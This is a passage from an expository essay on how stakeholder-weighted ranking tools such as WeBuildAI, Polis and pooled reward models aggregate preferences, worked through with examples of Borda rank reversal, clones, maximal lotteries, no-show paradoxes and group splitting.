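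Each participant saw pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty rate, the organisation's size and the weeks since its last donation. Everyone answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and 13 people later answered 50 to 100 more. The researchers trained one model per person. The model multiplies each of a recipient's factors by a weight and adds the results to get a score. In the model, the person's impression of a recipient is this score plus random noise, and the person picks whichever recipient makes the better impression. Training finds the weights that best fit the person's choices.

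Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with their learned model. Ten kept the learned model and five preferred their own rule. Lee and colleagues tested both on 50 new pairs for 14 of the participants. The learned models predicted 83% of choices on average, ranging from 56% to 94% across participants, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%.

A fixed formula, the Borda count, then merges the rankings. In each model's ranking, the first of *m* eligible recipients gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0. All but one participant thought a stakeholder's influence should depend on their role, and the average of their suggestions became the group weights: 46% for staff, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Even the donors gave donors the lowest weight or one tied for lowest. Each group's votes are split evenly among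 its members, so out of 100 votes an employee has about 15, a recipient 3, a volunteer just over 3 and a donor just under 2.

The dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the highest totals, with the average rank each group gave them and the factors on which they stand out. The dispatcher still makes the choice. The list often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those as well. Such omissions are typical of Borda, which favors options that rank fairly high with everyone over options that only some groups love.

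### How far the tool went into use

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, so no food was delivered on its recommendations. Under human dispatchers, the half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of donations, and under the algorithm the corresponding half got about 20%. The median trip was also slightly shorter under the algorithm, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

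WeBuildAI appears to be a research prototype. The researchers built its interface into software that 412 Food Rescue already used, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. In their paper, the researchers list field deployment as the next step. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls the system "implemented" but reports no field results. In a spring lecture, Procaccia (2026), one of the designers, still showed only the results on historical data.

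412 Food Rescue now uses a different ranking tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software platform that food rescue groups share. The feature removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't received food for a while. Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, helped choose the factors, but the description mentions no vote among stakeholders. An organisation's distance and the time since its last donation don't depend on which other organisations are listed, so a score based only on them would be menu independent. The description doesn't include the exact method the tool uses to combine them.

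### A recipient that everyone ranks below another

This example uses WeBuildAI's weights and invented rankings to show how a Borda count can reverse the order of two options. Staff and donors, with 57 votes between them, prefer organisation P to organisation Q, while recipients and volunteers, with 43 votes, prefer Q. Then a third organisation, R, becomes available.

| | Votes | P and Q only | With R |
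|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and donors | 57 | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| Recipients and volunteers | 43 | Q, P | Q, R, P |

With only P and Q as options, P leads by 57 to 43. When R is added, P gets 57 × 2 = 114 points, Q gets 57 × 1 + 43 × 2 = 143, and R gets 43. Q now leads P, although every stakeholder still orders P and Q as before and ranks R below Q.

The order of P and Q reverses because each vote moves the gap between them by one point, plus one more for every option the voter ranks between them. Without R, P leads by 57 − 43 = 14. The 43 recipients and volunteers rank R between Q and P, so each of their votes moves the gap by two points, and Q leads by 2 × 43 − 57 = 29. An option that everyone ranks below both P and Q, or above both, would have no effect on the gap.

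A Borda count therefore treats the number of options in between as a measure of how strongly someone prefers Q to P. But, as Sen warned, many options can crowd into a small gap in someone's preferences. This could easily happen in WeBuildAI, because two pantries in the same neighbourhood have similar factors, so each learned model gives them similar scores and tends to rank them close together. Voting theorists call options clones if no voter ranks anything else between them, as is the case with Q and R. A charity that registered a second, slightly less attractive site could lift its first site above a rival.

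One extra site has little effect when the list is long. The 2018 data had 380 eligible recipients, so a recipient's average score could run from 0 to 379. One more option can change the gap between two averages by at most one point, so it would reverse only pairs that were nearly level. But several sites can join or leave the list at once. In their test, Lee and colleagues excluded recipients that were closed or couldn't handle the type of food. If a tool does this before the count, the order of P and Q can depend on which other pantries are open that afternoon. If it ranks the whole register first and then removes the closed ones, opening hours no longer affect the order. In the example, Q would then lead P whether or not R was open. The register serves the same purpose as fixed anchors, although a new registration can still change the order.

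Lee and colleagues measured fairness and distance but not rank reversal, so we can't tell from their results how often real recipients would swap places. The same arithmetic applies beyond food donations. Some tools that researchers built on language models in 2025 also merge stakeholders' rankings by an influence-weighted Borda count. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons can also end up ordering answers by Borda count, even if nobody chose that method.

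### PROMETHEE II

Someone who dislikes voting rules might use PROMETHEE II, which the decision analyst Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982. Like the ELECTRE methods, it ranks options by comparing them in pairs. For each pair, it adds the weights of the criteria (here, the stakeholders) that favor one option and subtracts the weights of those that favor the other. An option's net flow is the average of these differences over all the other options.

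In this simplest form, the ranking is the same as weighted Borda's. If nobody is indifferent between any two options and the weights add up to 1, an option with a weighted Borda score of *B* among *m* options has a net flow of 2*B*/(*m* − 1) − 1, which increases with *B*. With only P and Q, their net flows are 0.14 and −0.14. Adding R leaves P at 0.14 but raises Q to 0.43.

PROMETHEE II also lets the user make small differences in score count for less than large ones. For example, a stakeholder's preference can grow in proportion to the difference in score until it reaches full strength at a preset threshold. If no difference exceeds the threshold, the net flows rank the options in the same order as a weighted sum of scores with fixed divisors, so the ranking is menu independent. Two tools that both run PROMETHEE II can therefore react differently to R, depending on a setting that a user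 may have left at its default.

### Why the designers chose Borda

WeBuildAI's votes come from models that sometimes mispredict what the stakeholders they represent would choose. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones.

Kahng and colleagues assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of that person's true ranking. In their noise model, the Mallows model, a ranking's probability is multiplied by φ, a number between 0 and 1, for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Neighbours in the true ranking therefore swap fairly often, while options far apart almost never do. They proved that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that the errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options,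 they saw no reversals at the three lowest noise levels. At higher levels, the reversals were concentrated among options with similar scores.

They proved that no such guarantee holds for pairwise majority rules. When the majority preferences between pairs of options form a consistent order, these rules rank the options in that order. Their counterexample has the same structure as the example with P, Q and R. Slightly more than half the voters rank P first and Q second, and everyone else ranks Q first and P last, so the true majority prefers P. But P and Q are neighbours in the larger group's rankings, so prediction errors swap them for many of those voters and for hardly any in the smaller group. The predicted majority then prefers Q.

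With WeBuildAI's weights, one mistake could reverse the ranking of P and Q. If the model of a single employee wrongly put Q above P, P's support would drop from 57 votes to about 42. In a Borda count over 380 recipients, the same mistake would change the gap between P's and Q's average scores by only 0.3 points.

Borda does well in the counterexample because it ranks Q above P from the start. It takes account of how far down the smaller group ranks P, and a few swaps between neighbouring options don't change that. But it measures this distance by counting the other options on the list, so the same sensitivity to position that protects Borda from prediction errors also lets R reverse the order of P and Q.

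The designers' argument still matters, since a learned model that gets 83% of choices right makes many errors. But the theorem compares true and predicted rankings of one fixed list of options, so it guarantees nothing when the list changes. It also relies on errors averaging out over many equal voters. WeBuildAI has 23 voters, but three of them hold 46% of the votes, so errors average out only about as well as they would with 12 equal voters. Most importantly, Kahng and colleagues compared only rules that take rankings as input. Their result is a good reason to prefer Borda to a majority rule when the models are noisy, but it doesn't show that a tool should reduce its models' scores to rankings.

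Lee and colleagues also report that participants liked the method, and several called it democratic. However, three of them had trouble thinking of any alternative, and the explanation they received covered how the points add up but not what happens when an option is added or removed.

### Majority rules and clones

Under a pairwise majority rule, P beats both Q and R by 57 to 43, and Q beats R by 100 to 0. The order is therefore P, Q, R, and removing R leaves P ahead of Q. The drawback is that whenever staff and donors share a favourite, it wins, however low everyone else ranks it.

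Majority rules have a problem when the majorities form a cycle. This can happen with WeBuildAI's weights, as another set of invented rankings shows. Staff (46 votes) rank three recipients A, B, C. Recipients and donors (35 votes together) rank them B, C, A, and volunteers (19 votes) rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 81 to 19, and C beats A by 54 to 46.

Any ranking of these three options must contradict at least one of the majorities. If the option outside the contradicted pair is removed, a rule that follows the majority between two options must reverse that pair. No such rule can therefore be menu independent, and this includes weighted Borda, which follows the majority when only two options remain. Ranked pairs, for example, accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, so it ranks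 the options A, B, C. If B closes for the day, C moves ahead of A because a majority prefers C to A.

A dominated option can't form a cycle of three with the option that dominates it. If everyone ranks A above B, then everyone who ranks B above C also ranks A above C, so A beats C whenever B beats C.

Some rules in this family are clone-proof, meaning that adding a clone of one option doesn't change whether any of the others wins. These include ranked pairs and Schulze's method, which compares chains of majorities, but not Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an option beats. In the cycle above, A, B and C tie under Copeland's method because each beats one rival. If we add a copy of C that everyone ranks just below C, B ranks above A. B now beats both C and the copy, while A still beats only one rival.

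A stricter condition, composition-consistency, also governs which member of a group of clones a rule selects. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) explains that plain clone-proofness leaves this open. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that no rule without an element of chance can satisfy both composition-consistency and population-consistency, which is close to reinforcement and which Borda satisfies. A designer who wants the full protection against clones must therefore give up some of Borda's consistency when groups of voters merge, or let chance play a part in the tool's choice.

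### Maximal lotteries

The same paper proves that the maximal lottery is the only random rule that meets both conditions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains how to find it by solving a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option has more support wins the difference in votes. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming options that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. It can be found quickly by linear programming.

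P beats both Q and R, so the lottery gives P a probability of 100%, whether or not R is available. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 62 votes, C beats A by 8 and A beats B by 30, so A gets 62%, B gets 8% and C gets 30%. The table compares the lottery with other methods and shows what happens when B closes.

| Method | A, B and C | B closed |
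|---|---|---|
| Weighted Borda | B 116, A 111, C 73 | C 54, A 46 |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C | C, A |
| Maximal lottery | A 62%, C 30%, B 8% | C 100% |
| First choice of a random stakeholder | A 46%, B 35%, C 19% | C 54%, A 46% |

Under every method, A is ahead of C until B closes, and C is ahead afterwards. The change is most abrupt under the maximal lottery, where losing B, which had only an 8% chance, cuts A's chance from 62% to zero.

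This is consistent with the claim in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA, because that claim rests on a theorem by Brandl and Brandt about collective preferences, not choices. They assume that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better result, and they allow collective preferences to run in cycles, which Arrow did not. Under these assumptions, the collective preference between A and C depends only on what people think of A and C. C beats A by 54 to 46 whether or not B is open, so that preference doesn't change when B closes. The choice does change, because with B available the cycle leaves no single best option and the lottery has to spread its probability.

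Maximal lotteries guarantee that removing an option with no chance of selection does not change the lottery. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals. The lottery gives three proposals probabilities of one sixth, one sixth and two thirds, and these stay the same if someone withdraws the fourth. An option that everyone ranks below another never gets any probability, so removing a dominated option such as R never changes the lottery.

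Adding R also makes no difference if the system draws a stakeholder at random, in proportion to the votes, and takes that person's first choice. P has a 57% chance and Q a 43% chance with or without R, and the smaller group isn't shut out. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that this rule satisfies population-consistency and plain clone-proofness, but not the stricter condition. Over hundreds of donations, either kind of lottery would divide the food in proportion to the chances it assigns. But a dispatcher with one van of produce needs a recommendation now, and a pantry that missed out may find a random draw hard to accept.

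### One formula instead of a vote

The Borda count uses only the order of the scores that WeBuildAI's learned models give recipients, so it treats the number of options ranked between two recipients as a measure of how far apart they are. A tool could use the scores directly. Suppose the models of staff and donors, with a combined weight of 57, put P ahead of Q by 0.1 points, and those of recipients and volunteers, with a combined weight of 43, put Q ahead by 0.2. Then Q ranks above P, because 43 × 0.2 = 8.6 is more than 57 × 0.1 = 5.7, and adding a third recipient cannot change their order.

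If all the models are weighted sums of the same factors, adding the scores is the same as averaging the weights. The result is a single fixed formula, like the lung score. It is menu independent because each recipient's total depends only on that recipient's own factors. An earlier study by Noothigattu and colleagues averaged models in this way for 1.3 million people's judgements about emergencies involving self-driving cars, where polling every model would have taken too long. According to Kahng and colleagues, almost all reasonable voting rules agree on the outcome under a merged model of this type, though merging may reduce accuracy.

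The scores need a common scale before they are added. The learning method assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a person who answers very consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, without necessarily caring more. The usual remedy is to divide each person's weights by their vector length. Unlike the vector length of the scores, this doesn't depend on which options are available, but it does depend on the units. Measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes would change each person's vector length by a different proportion, so someone has to fix a range for each factor in advance.

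Averaging can still treat a minority badly. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) require that a group with a share α of the population agree with the final ranking on at least a share α of all pairs of options. The ordinary average can fail this requirement completely. WeBuildAI's participants disagreed about whether to favor large or small organisations. If they cared about nothing else, with 57% of the weight for large and 43% for small, the two groups' formulas would be exact opposites. The average would favor the larger organisation every time, and the minority would disagree with the ranking on every pair.

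Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It treats each formula as a direction in space and picks the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's formula. If the options' factors are spread evenly in all directions, two formulas separated by an angle *d* agree on a share 1 − *d*/180° of pairs. In the example, the angular mean lies 77.4° from the majority's formula and 102.6° from the minority's, so it agrees with them on 57% and 43% of pairs. They prove that, on average over many decisions, the angular mean agrees with every group on at least that group's share of pairs. They also prove that no fixed formula can guarantee this for every individual list of options, though the shortfall shrinks as the lists get longer.

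The example also exposes a weakness of the angular mean. A formula 77.4° away from a pure preference for size gives size a weight of only 0.22 and puts nearly all the rest on factors that neither group mentioned, such as travel time. Each group gets its share of agreement largely because the ranking follows factors irrelevant to both, which a dispatcher would struggle to explain to either group.

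Such extreme disagreement did not appear in the food-donation data. Baharav and colleagues tested equally weighted models of 19 WeBuildAI participants on randomly generated options. The angular mean and the ordinary average were only 1.1° apart. Under each of the five methods tested, including Borda, the person who agreed least with the results agreed on roughly 58% of pairs. To create sharper conflict, the researchers kept only the two factors on which people differed most. This table shows what the worst-off person then received, as a multiple of their proportional share, on the food-donation data and on a survey about kidney allocation.

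| Method | Food donations | Kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Borda | 1.7 | 11 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 |

Proportional Sequential Borda does best. It selects the Borda winner, reduces the influence of the voters who contributed most to that win, and repeats this for the next place. But its first pick is always the ordinary Borda winner, so adding R would still move Q ahead of P.

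These experiments tested proportionality, not rank reversal, but the stability of the averaged formulas follows from their form. For WeBuildAI's own participants, the results suggest that replacing the vote with an average would have harmed the worst-off person very little. The five people who preferred their handwritten rules are harder to include in an average, because those rules often gave a fixed number of points for each range of a factor, which no single set of weights can reproduce. A tool could still put the points from those rules and the learned scores on a common scale and add them, and each recipient's total would depend only on that recipient.

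## Adding, removing or splitting a stakeholder

Even when each option's total score doesn't depend on the other options, adding a stakeholder can change the ranking. In the simplest case, the new stakeholder has no preference between two options. A weighted sum then keeps those two in the same order, provided every existing stakeholder's weight shrinks by the same proportion.

### An indifferent newcomer in a weighted sum

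Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be stakeholder *i*'s utility for *x* on a fixed scale, and let the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The lead of *x* over *y* is

L = *w*₁[*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*)] + … + *w*ₙ[*u*ₙ(*x*) − *u*ₙ(*y*)]

Now a newcomer with utility *u* gets a share *t* of the total weight, and every existing weight shrinks by the factor 1 − *t*. The new lead is

L′ = (1 − *t*)L + *t*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]

If the newcomer is indifferent, the last term is zero and L′ = (1 − *t*)L. Since 1 − *t* is positive, the order of *x* and *y* stays the same, and a tie stays a tie. The same is true when an indifferent stakeholder leaves. A newcomer who prefers *y* strongly enough can reverse the order. If *x* leads by 0.05 and the newcomer gets 10% of the weight, the newcomer must prefer *y* by more than 0.45 to do so.

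The proof assumes that the scales stay fixed, but a new stakeholder can change them even when the options stay the same. Gonczarowski and Segev's scale, for example, ignores dominated options. It left *x* and *y* tied when two stakeholders scored *x* at 10 and 13, *y* at 6 and 20, and the dominated option *w* at 0 and 10. Suppose a third stakeholder is indifferent between *x* and *y*, scoring both at 0, and scores *w* at 10. Nothing dominates *w* any more, so the first two stakeholders' scales widen to include it, and *y* now leads *x* by 1.6 to 1.3.

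### Taking the newcomer's weight from one group

Proportional shrinking is easy to get wrong when people negotiate the weights. In an example using the food-donation weights that Lee and colleagues collected, P leads Q by 57 to 43, as before, because staff (46) and donors (11) prefer P, while recipients and volunteers prefer Q. The city's health department then joins with no view on P or Q, and gets 15 of the 100 points.

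| Who gives up the 15 points | For P | For Q | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the department joins) | 57 | 43 | – |
| Every group, in proportion | 48.45 | 36.55 | 15 |
| Every group, 3.75 points each | 49.5 | 35.5 | 15 |
| Staff only | 42 | 43 | 15 |

Taking the points from staff puts Q ahead, even though no one has changed their mind about P or Q and the newcomer is indifferent between them. This choice may still look fair, because staff hold the most points. Deducting equally from each group preserves the ranking here only because two groups back each option.

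The swap came from the cut in the staff's weight, not from the health department's indifference. If the department leaves again and staff stay at 31 points, Q still leads by 43 to 42. A tool can show this by recalculating in two steps, first with the old groups at their new weights and then with the new group included. If the order changes in the first step, whoever set the weights should have to justify reducing the staff's weight.

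P led by 14 points, so taking more than 14 points from P's supporters alone puts Q ahead. Someone who wants Q to win could therefore invite a respected group with no stake in the dispute and argue only that its points should come from P's supporters.

### Weights that depend on who else is present

The weights can come from a formula instead of negotiation. Softmax, a common choice in machine learning, assigns each stakeholder a number *d*ᵢ and a weight proportional to e^*d*ᵢ. The ratio of two weights is then e^(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ). If each number depends only on that stakeholder, adding or removing others doesn't change this ratio, which is Luce's axiom applied to weights instead of choices. Adding a stakeholder therefore shrinks all the existing weights by the same factor, and the proof above applies.

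*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes softmax weights of this kind for seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities, as part of a severity score for AI incidents. Each group's number combines its expertise, how much incidents affect it, and how well the scoring model fits it. Adding an eighth group would not change the ratios among the seven groups' weights, as long as nobody retrained the model. No regulator uses the score.

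The ratios between stakeholders' numbers can shift if a stakeholder's number includes a term for conflict with other stakeholders, as in the research prototype in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose Ana's number is 1.2 and Ben's is 1.0, and Ana prefers P to Q as strongly as Ben prefers Q to P. P ranks first. Cy then joins with the number 1.0 and no view on P or Q, but Cy's other demands clash with Ben's, so the conflict term adds 0.5 to Ben's number and to Cy's. Ben's number is now 1.5, higher than Ana's, so Q ranks above P.

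| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Cy joins | 55.0% | 45.0% | – | P |
| Cy joins, no conflict term | 37.9% | 31.0% | 31.0% | P |
| Cy joins, with conflict term | 27.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% | Q |

The last row has some justification when one plan has to settle everything at once, because Ben may lose out to Cy on other matters and the extra weight compensates him. That argument is much weaker when the tool is ranking P and Q on a question that Cy has no interest in. A newcomer can also change the scores as well as the weights if language-model agents revise their scores after seeing one another's.

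### Rules that look only at the worst-off

One alternative to adding scores is to rank each option by the lowest score any stakeholder gives it, which is meant to protect whoever does worst. Suppose two stakeholders score *x* at 6 and 4, and *y* at 8 and 3. The lowest scores are 4 and 3, so *x* leads. If a third stakeholder joins and scores both options at 2, that becomes the lowest score for each, so they tie.

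The tie matters because the tool still has to pick an option. If it breaks ties by total score, *y* wins by 13 to 12, so adding a stakeholder who is indifferent between the two options has in effect reversed their ranking.

The usual fix, leximin, compares the worst-off, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are 2, 4, 6 for *x* and 2, 3, 8 for *y*, so *x* leads again. This works for any indifferent newcomer. At the first place where the two sorted lists differ, the leader has a score *a* and the other option has a smaller score *b*. Adding the newcomer inserts the same score *c* into both lists.

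- If *c* is no higher than *b*, both lists shift by one place and the comparison is still *a* against *b*.
- If *c* is at least *a*, it lands further along and the comparison is unaffected.
- If *c* lies between them, the comparison becomes *c* against *b*, which the leader still wins.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applies a lowest-score rule in research on public consultations. It scores each statement by the lower of two opinion groups' agreement rates, so a statement scores well only if both groups support it. If a third group were added that agreed with every statement at the same very low rate, all the statements would tie.

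Leximin doesn't help when the newcomer is almost indifferent. If the newcomer above scores *y* at 2.1 instead of 2, *y* wins under either version of the rule. This doesn't violate any condition on indifferent stakeholders, because the newcomer does prefer *y*. But a preference of 0.1 has outweighed everyone else's, and few people could meaningfully give scores that precise.

### Voters who lose by turning up

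With ranked votes, rules that add points again satisfy both reinforcement and participation. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defines a scoring rule as one that gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, never more for a lower place than for a higher one. Borda is a scoring rule, and so is plurality, which counts only first places. Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because if *x* leads *y* in each of two groups, its leads add up when the groups merge. They satisfy participation because a new voter who prefers *x* to *y* never gives *y* more points than *x*.

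In 1975, Peyton Young proved a converse for rules that pick winners from rankings and treat all voters alike and all options alike. He showed that only scoring rules also satisfy both reinforcement and a form of continuity. Reinforcement means that when two groups have winners in common, the merged group picks exactly those winners. Continuity here means that enough copies of a group with a single winner will outweigh any other fixed group. John Smith had published a matching result for full rankings in 1973. So a designer who wants this guarantee when groups merge has to award points by place, and must then accept that adding an option can reverse the order of two others, as adding R did with P and Q.

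A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the option that beats every other one head to head, whenever there is one. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four options and 25 voters, no such rule satisfies participation, which requires that no voter get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) used automated logic software to lower the number to 12 voters, and found a rule that satisfies both conditions for up to 11. The name "no-show paradox" comes from Fishburn and Brams, who had found the same fault in the single transferable vote, a rule that eliminates candidates one at a time.

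Here is a case for ranked pairs. Thirteen people vote, and then two more join.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | C, D, B, A |
| 2 newcomers | A, B, C, D |

| Majority | 13 voters | 15 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 9–4 | 11–4 |
| B over C | 9–4 | 11–4 |
| D over B | 9–4 | 9–6 |
| C over D | 8–5 | 10–5 |
| B over A | 8–5 | 8–7 |
| C over A | 8–5 | 8–7 |

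With 13 voters, ranked pairs accepts the three 9–4 majorities, which give the order A, D, B, C, and skips the rest because each would complete a cycle. With 15 voters, the rule considers C over D before D over B. Having accepted B over C and C over D, it has to skip D over B, which allows it to accept B over A. The new order is B, C, A, D. The two newcomers like A best, and A would have won if they had not voted. Their votes hurt A because they ranked C above D, although they liked both of these options less than A and B.

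Under Borda, B leads A by 21 to 19 before the newcomers vote, and they bring A level at 25 each.

Moulin's theorem shows that every Condorcet-consistent rule has some case like this, but not that such cases are common. If A already beats every rival, adding voters who put A first can't make it lose. The problem can arise when majority preferences form a cycle, so that no option beats all the others.

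Some tools, such as the angular mean, treat each person's view as a direction. *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) proves that no rule for combining directions can satisfy participation, accept every combination of views and avoid sudden jumps in the result. The setting is narrow, and stakeholders who broadly agree may never run into the problem.

### Splitting and duplicating stakeholders

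So far, each added stakeholder has been a new person or group. A tool also has to handle people who appear twice and groups that split, and the result depends on whether it counts people or groups.

Suppose 60 tenants prefer P, while 30 owners and 10 shopkeepers prefer Q.

| | One vote per person | Equal share per group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | P leads, 60–40 | Q leads, 67–33 |
| Owners sign up 25 more supporters | Q leads, 65–60 | Q leads, 67–33 |
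| Tenants register as three groups instead of one | P leads, 60–40 | P leads, 60–40 |

Weighting groups by their number of members favors large groups and rewards them for recruiting, even if the recruits are fake. Giving every group equal weight favors small groups, since each shopkeeper then has six times the weight of a tenant, and it rewards groups for splitting.

A compromise between counting people and counting groups leaves an incentive both to add members and to split. Suppose a group of *n* people has a weight proportional to *n* to the power *a*, where *a* = 1 counts people and *a* = 0 counts groups. Doubling the membership multiplies the group's weight by 2^*a*. Splitting the group into equal halves multiplies its total weight by 2^(1−*a*). These two factors always multiply to 2, so reducing one increases the other. With a square root, *a* = ½, doubling and splitting each increase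 the weight by about 41% before the tool rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Fixed group shares can also produce a no-show paradox in an ordinary weighted sum. In the earlier example, residents and businesses each held half the weight, and adding an indifferent second resident put *y* ahead. Adding one who prefers *x* by 0.1 does the same. The residents' average preference for *x* drops from 0.4 to 0.25, below the businesses' 0.3 for *y*, so *y* leads by 0.025 even though the newcomer preferred *x*. As with the 15 points, this happens because all of the newcomer's weight comes from someone on the same side.

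Lowest-score rules ignore exact duplicates, because repeating a score can't change the minimum. Leximin fixes the problem with indifferent newcomers, but duplicates can change its ranking. Suppose Ann scores *x* at 3 and *y* at 4, while Ben scores *x* at 5 and *y* at 3. The sorted scores are 3, 5 for *x* and 3, 4 for *y*, so *x* leads. If Ann registers twice, they become 3, 3, 5 for *x* and 3, 4, 4 for *y*, and *y* leads.

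The people who run the tool have the most opportunity for abuse, because they usually decide which groups exist and who belongs to each. They can split a group that agrees with them, merge two that don't, or move people between groups. Under the food-donation weights, moving one of the six volunteers into the three-person staff group would raise the weight of that person's vote from about 3 points in 100 to 11.5.

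If the tool counts people, the main safeguard is checking identities. If it counts groups, a group that splits should divide its old share among its parts, so the three tenant groups would still have one third between them. But then someone has to decide whether a students' association is a new stakeholder or part of the tenant group. That decision is easier to trust if the operator publishes the rule for admitting groups before anyone knows which options will be close.

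### How Polis regroups people as they join

In Polis, the groups change while people vote. Polis is an open-source tool for public consultation in which participants write short statements about an issue and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses the votes from 119 consultations and lists governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands among the tool's users.

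Nobody assigns people to groups in advance. The software learns the groups from the votes and updates them as new votes arrive. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure:

1. Put the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Leave out people with fewer than seven votes, and fill each gap with the average vote on that statement.
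2. Reduce the table to a two-dimensional map along the directions in which the votes differ most. Move people who voted on few statements outwards, because the averages pull them towards the centre.
3. Sort people who are close together on the map into two to five groups, using the number of groups that separates them most clearly.
4. Change the number of groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row.

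A fixed formula then scores each statement for agreement across groups by calculating (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2) for each group and multiplying the results. Organisers can sort statements by this score to look for common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low, which is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

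When group rates are multiplied, a group with the same rate for two statements doesn't change their order, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. But the 1 added to the agree votes and the 2 added to the total make the rate depend slightly on how many members voted. For example, 8 agree votes out of 10 give a rate of 0.75, and 80 out of 100 give 0.79. A group that supports two statements equally can therefore change their order if more of its members voted on one of them.

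Splitting a group has a larger effect, because every group counts equally whatever its size. In this invented case, group 2 divides into halves that vote alike:

| | Rate in group 1 | Rate in group 2 | Score with two groups | Score after group 2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| Statement Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.420 | 0.294 |

X led before the split and Y leads after it, though no one has changed a vote. In a real split, the two new groups would vote differently from each other, because the software separates people by how they vote. Raising each group's rate to the power of its share of participants would prevent the swap, because the two halves together would count for as much as the whole. But it would also give large groups more influence, which the score is meant to prevent.

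The number of groups depends on more than the votes. Each update starts from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups. Gelauff recomputed the number from the final votes alone. The result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 consultations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are better. The comparison covers only the number of groups, so it doesn't show how often a different grouping would change which statement comes first.

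People who join later may also vote on different statements. The software is designed to show some statements more often than others, partly according to earlier votes. By Gelauff's calculation, a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, other things being equal. (A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

Duplicates are hard to rule out. Polis recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can count as several people. Each copy must cast enough votes to enter the map, but copies that all vote alike could form their own group and lower the score of any statement they opposed, as a real minority can.

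Organisers can also influence the ranking less visibly, by rejecting statements. The software blanks out the votes on a rejected statement before forming the groups. This can move people from one group to another and change the scores of the remaining statements, so the ranking is not menu independent. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected, 11% of them automatic votes by the people who wrote the statements. The rejected statements stood out more for how often voters passed on them than for how often voters disagreed, so many may simply have been unclear.

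An auditor can't test any of this by deleting one participant and rerunning the official analysis, because the public data contain only the final state and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes. They could then score the statements with two, three, four and five groups, and treat two statements as tied if their order changes with the number of groups.

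## Reward models trained on many people's comparisons

Developers of a standard reward model pool everyone's comparisons, so the model can end up ranking answers by Borda count. WeBuildAI, by contrast, keeps a model of each participant, and Polis sorts people into groups.

### Fitting one score to many people's choices

In each comparison, someone reads a prompt and two answers and picks the answer they prefer. Developers usually turn these choices into scores, called rewards, with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* depends only on the gap between their rewards, *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*):

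P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

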